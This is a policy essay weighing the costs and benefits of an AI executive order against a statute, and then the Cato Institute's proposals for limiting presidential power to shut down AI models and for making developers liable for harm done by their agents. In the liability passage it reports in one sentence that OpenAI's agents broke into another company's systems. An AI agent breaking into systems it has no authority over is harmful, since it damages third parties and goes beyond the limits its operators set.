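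Suppose an executive order provides 1 unit of benefit a year and lasts 1.25 years, about as long as Biden's did, while a statute would provide 1 unit a year for ten years. The order is then worth 1.25 units and the statute 10. The order does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance that Congress passes the statute by more than 12.5 percentage points (1.25 divided by 10).

| Assumptions | Value of the order | Value of the statute | Break-even fall in the statute's chance |
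|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.25 | 10 | 12.5 points |
| The order does a quarter as much good each year | 0.31 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| The statute does twice as much good each year | 1.25 | 20 | 6.3 points |
| Early benefits count double | 2.5 | 10 | 25 points |
| The order leaves behind staff and methods worth 0.25 units a year for ten years | 3.75 | 10 | 37.5 points |
| The order has an even chance of lasting 5.25 years instead | 3.25 | 10 | 32.5 points |

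The second row is closest to Green-Lowe's view. If the order did very little good, even a small setback in Congress outweighed that good. Advocates who thought dangerous models might arrive within a few years would prefer the fourth row, because a benefit in 2024 might matter much more to them than one in 2030. The last row describes the choice as it looked in 2023, when a Democratic victory the following year could have kept the order in force until January 2029.

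If Congress had only a 10 per cent chance of passing the statute, the order could lower that chance by at most 10 points, and under the first set of assumptions the order would still be worth having. People who thought Congress was very unlikely to pass the statute were therefore right to want the order, unless they also thought it would do very little good. Green-Lowe's objection holds only if Congress had a reasonable chance of acting at some point in the following years.

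An executive order could also do harm by delaying a statute. Suppose the statute was certain to pass eventually, but would be useful only until a fixed date, when the technology would outgrow it. An order that delayed the statute by more than 1.25 years would do more harm than good.

The best evidence that Biden's order did this kind of damage is that in July 2024 Ted Cruz attacked the bill to codify the AI Safety Institute as a way to expand the order. The bill might have met less resistance without the order. But the administration set up the institute to carry out the order's tasks, so without the order there might have been no institute to codify.

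Later evidence suggests that any damage was temporary. By mid-2026 Republicans were sponsoring bills on CAISI and on audits of frontier developers, and the hardest disputes were over state laws and money. Nobody can know what Congress would have done if Biden had waited, but a lasting fall of 12.5 points looks unlikely, though a fall of three points is quite possible. Whether the order was worth pursuing therefore depends heavily on how much good it did while it lasted.

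### When discretion is the danger

Green-Lowe complained that the order did too little. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried instead that presidents already have too much freedom to decide what happens to AI models. It argued that an official who can shut down a dangerous model can also shut one down because the president dislikes the company that owns it or the content it produces.

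This objection is weak against Biden's order, which gave nobody the power to stop a model, but much stronger against relying on executive action in general, as the Trump administration showed in June 2026 by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models. Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Carrying out that threat would have required a different power from the one behind Biden's reporting duty, so Biden had not made that easier for him. But advocates who had welcomed a broad use of the act in 2023 could hardly be comfortable with the threat.

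The Cato Institute wants Congress to set strict conditions on any power to shut down a model:

- The law should name the agency responsible and define the danger as objectively as possible.
- The government should have to prove its case, instead of the developer having to prove that its model is safe.
- A judge should approve the shutdown first, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

It points to a draft bill from Anthropic for a possible definition of the danger. The bill covers a model that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The three state laws use the same figures.

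That definition leaves room for dispute because officials would have to act before a disaster, when they could only predict the deaths, and they would be asking a judge to accept that prediction. A compute threshold is far more objective, but it is a poor indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous. The government needs some discretion if it is to prevent harm at all.

Judges are also an uncertain safeguard. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic partly because the majority thought the department's fears were reasonable. Judicial review would still improve on the June export controls, which made Anthropic switch off its models before anyone outside the government had examined the evidence. The Cato Institute accepts that its safeguards would slow the response to a real emergency.

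The Cato Institute also suggests making companies pay for the harm their AI agents cause. An employer is generally liable when an employee injures someone in the course of work, but Cato argues that current law does not treat AI agents the same way, even when they break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did. Extending liability to AI agents would give developers a reason to contain them without giving the president new power over developers. Liability would work less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for, which are the kind safety advocates worry about most.

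A president cannot provide most of these protections by executive order, because he cannot bind his successor, change liability law or give judges new powers. Advocates who want lasting rules and libertarians who want to restrain the president therefore both need Congress to act. They would still disagree about what Congress should pass, since the Cato Institute also wants federal law to override state AI rules. They might bargain over the FRONTIER Act, for example, because requiring the Commerce Secretary to convince a judge before suspending work on a model would answer the libertarians' main objection to that power.
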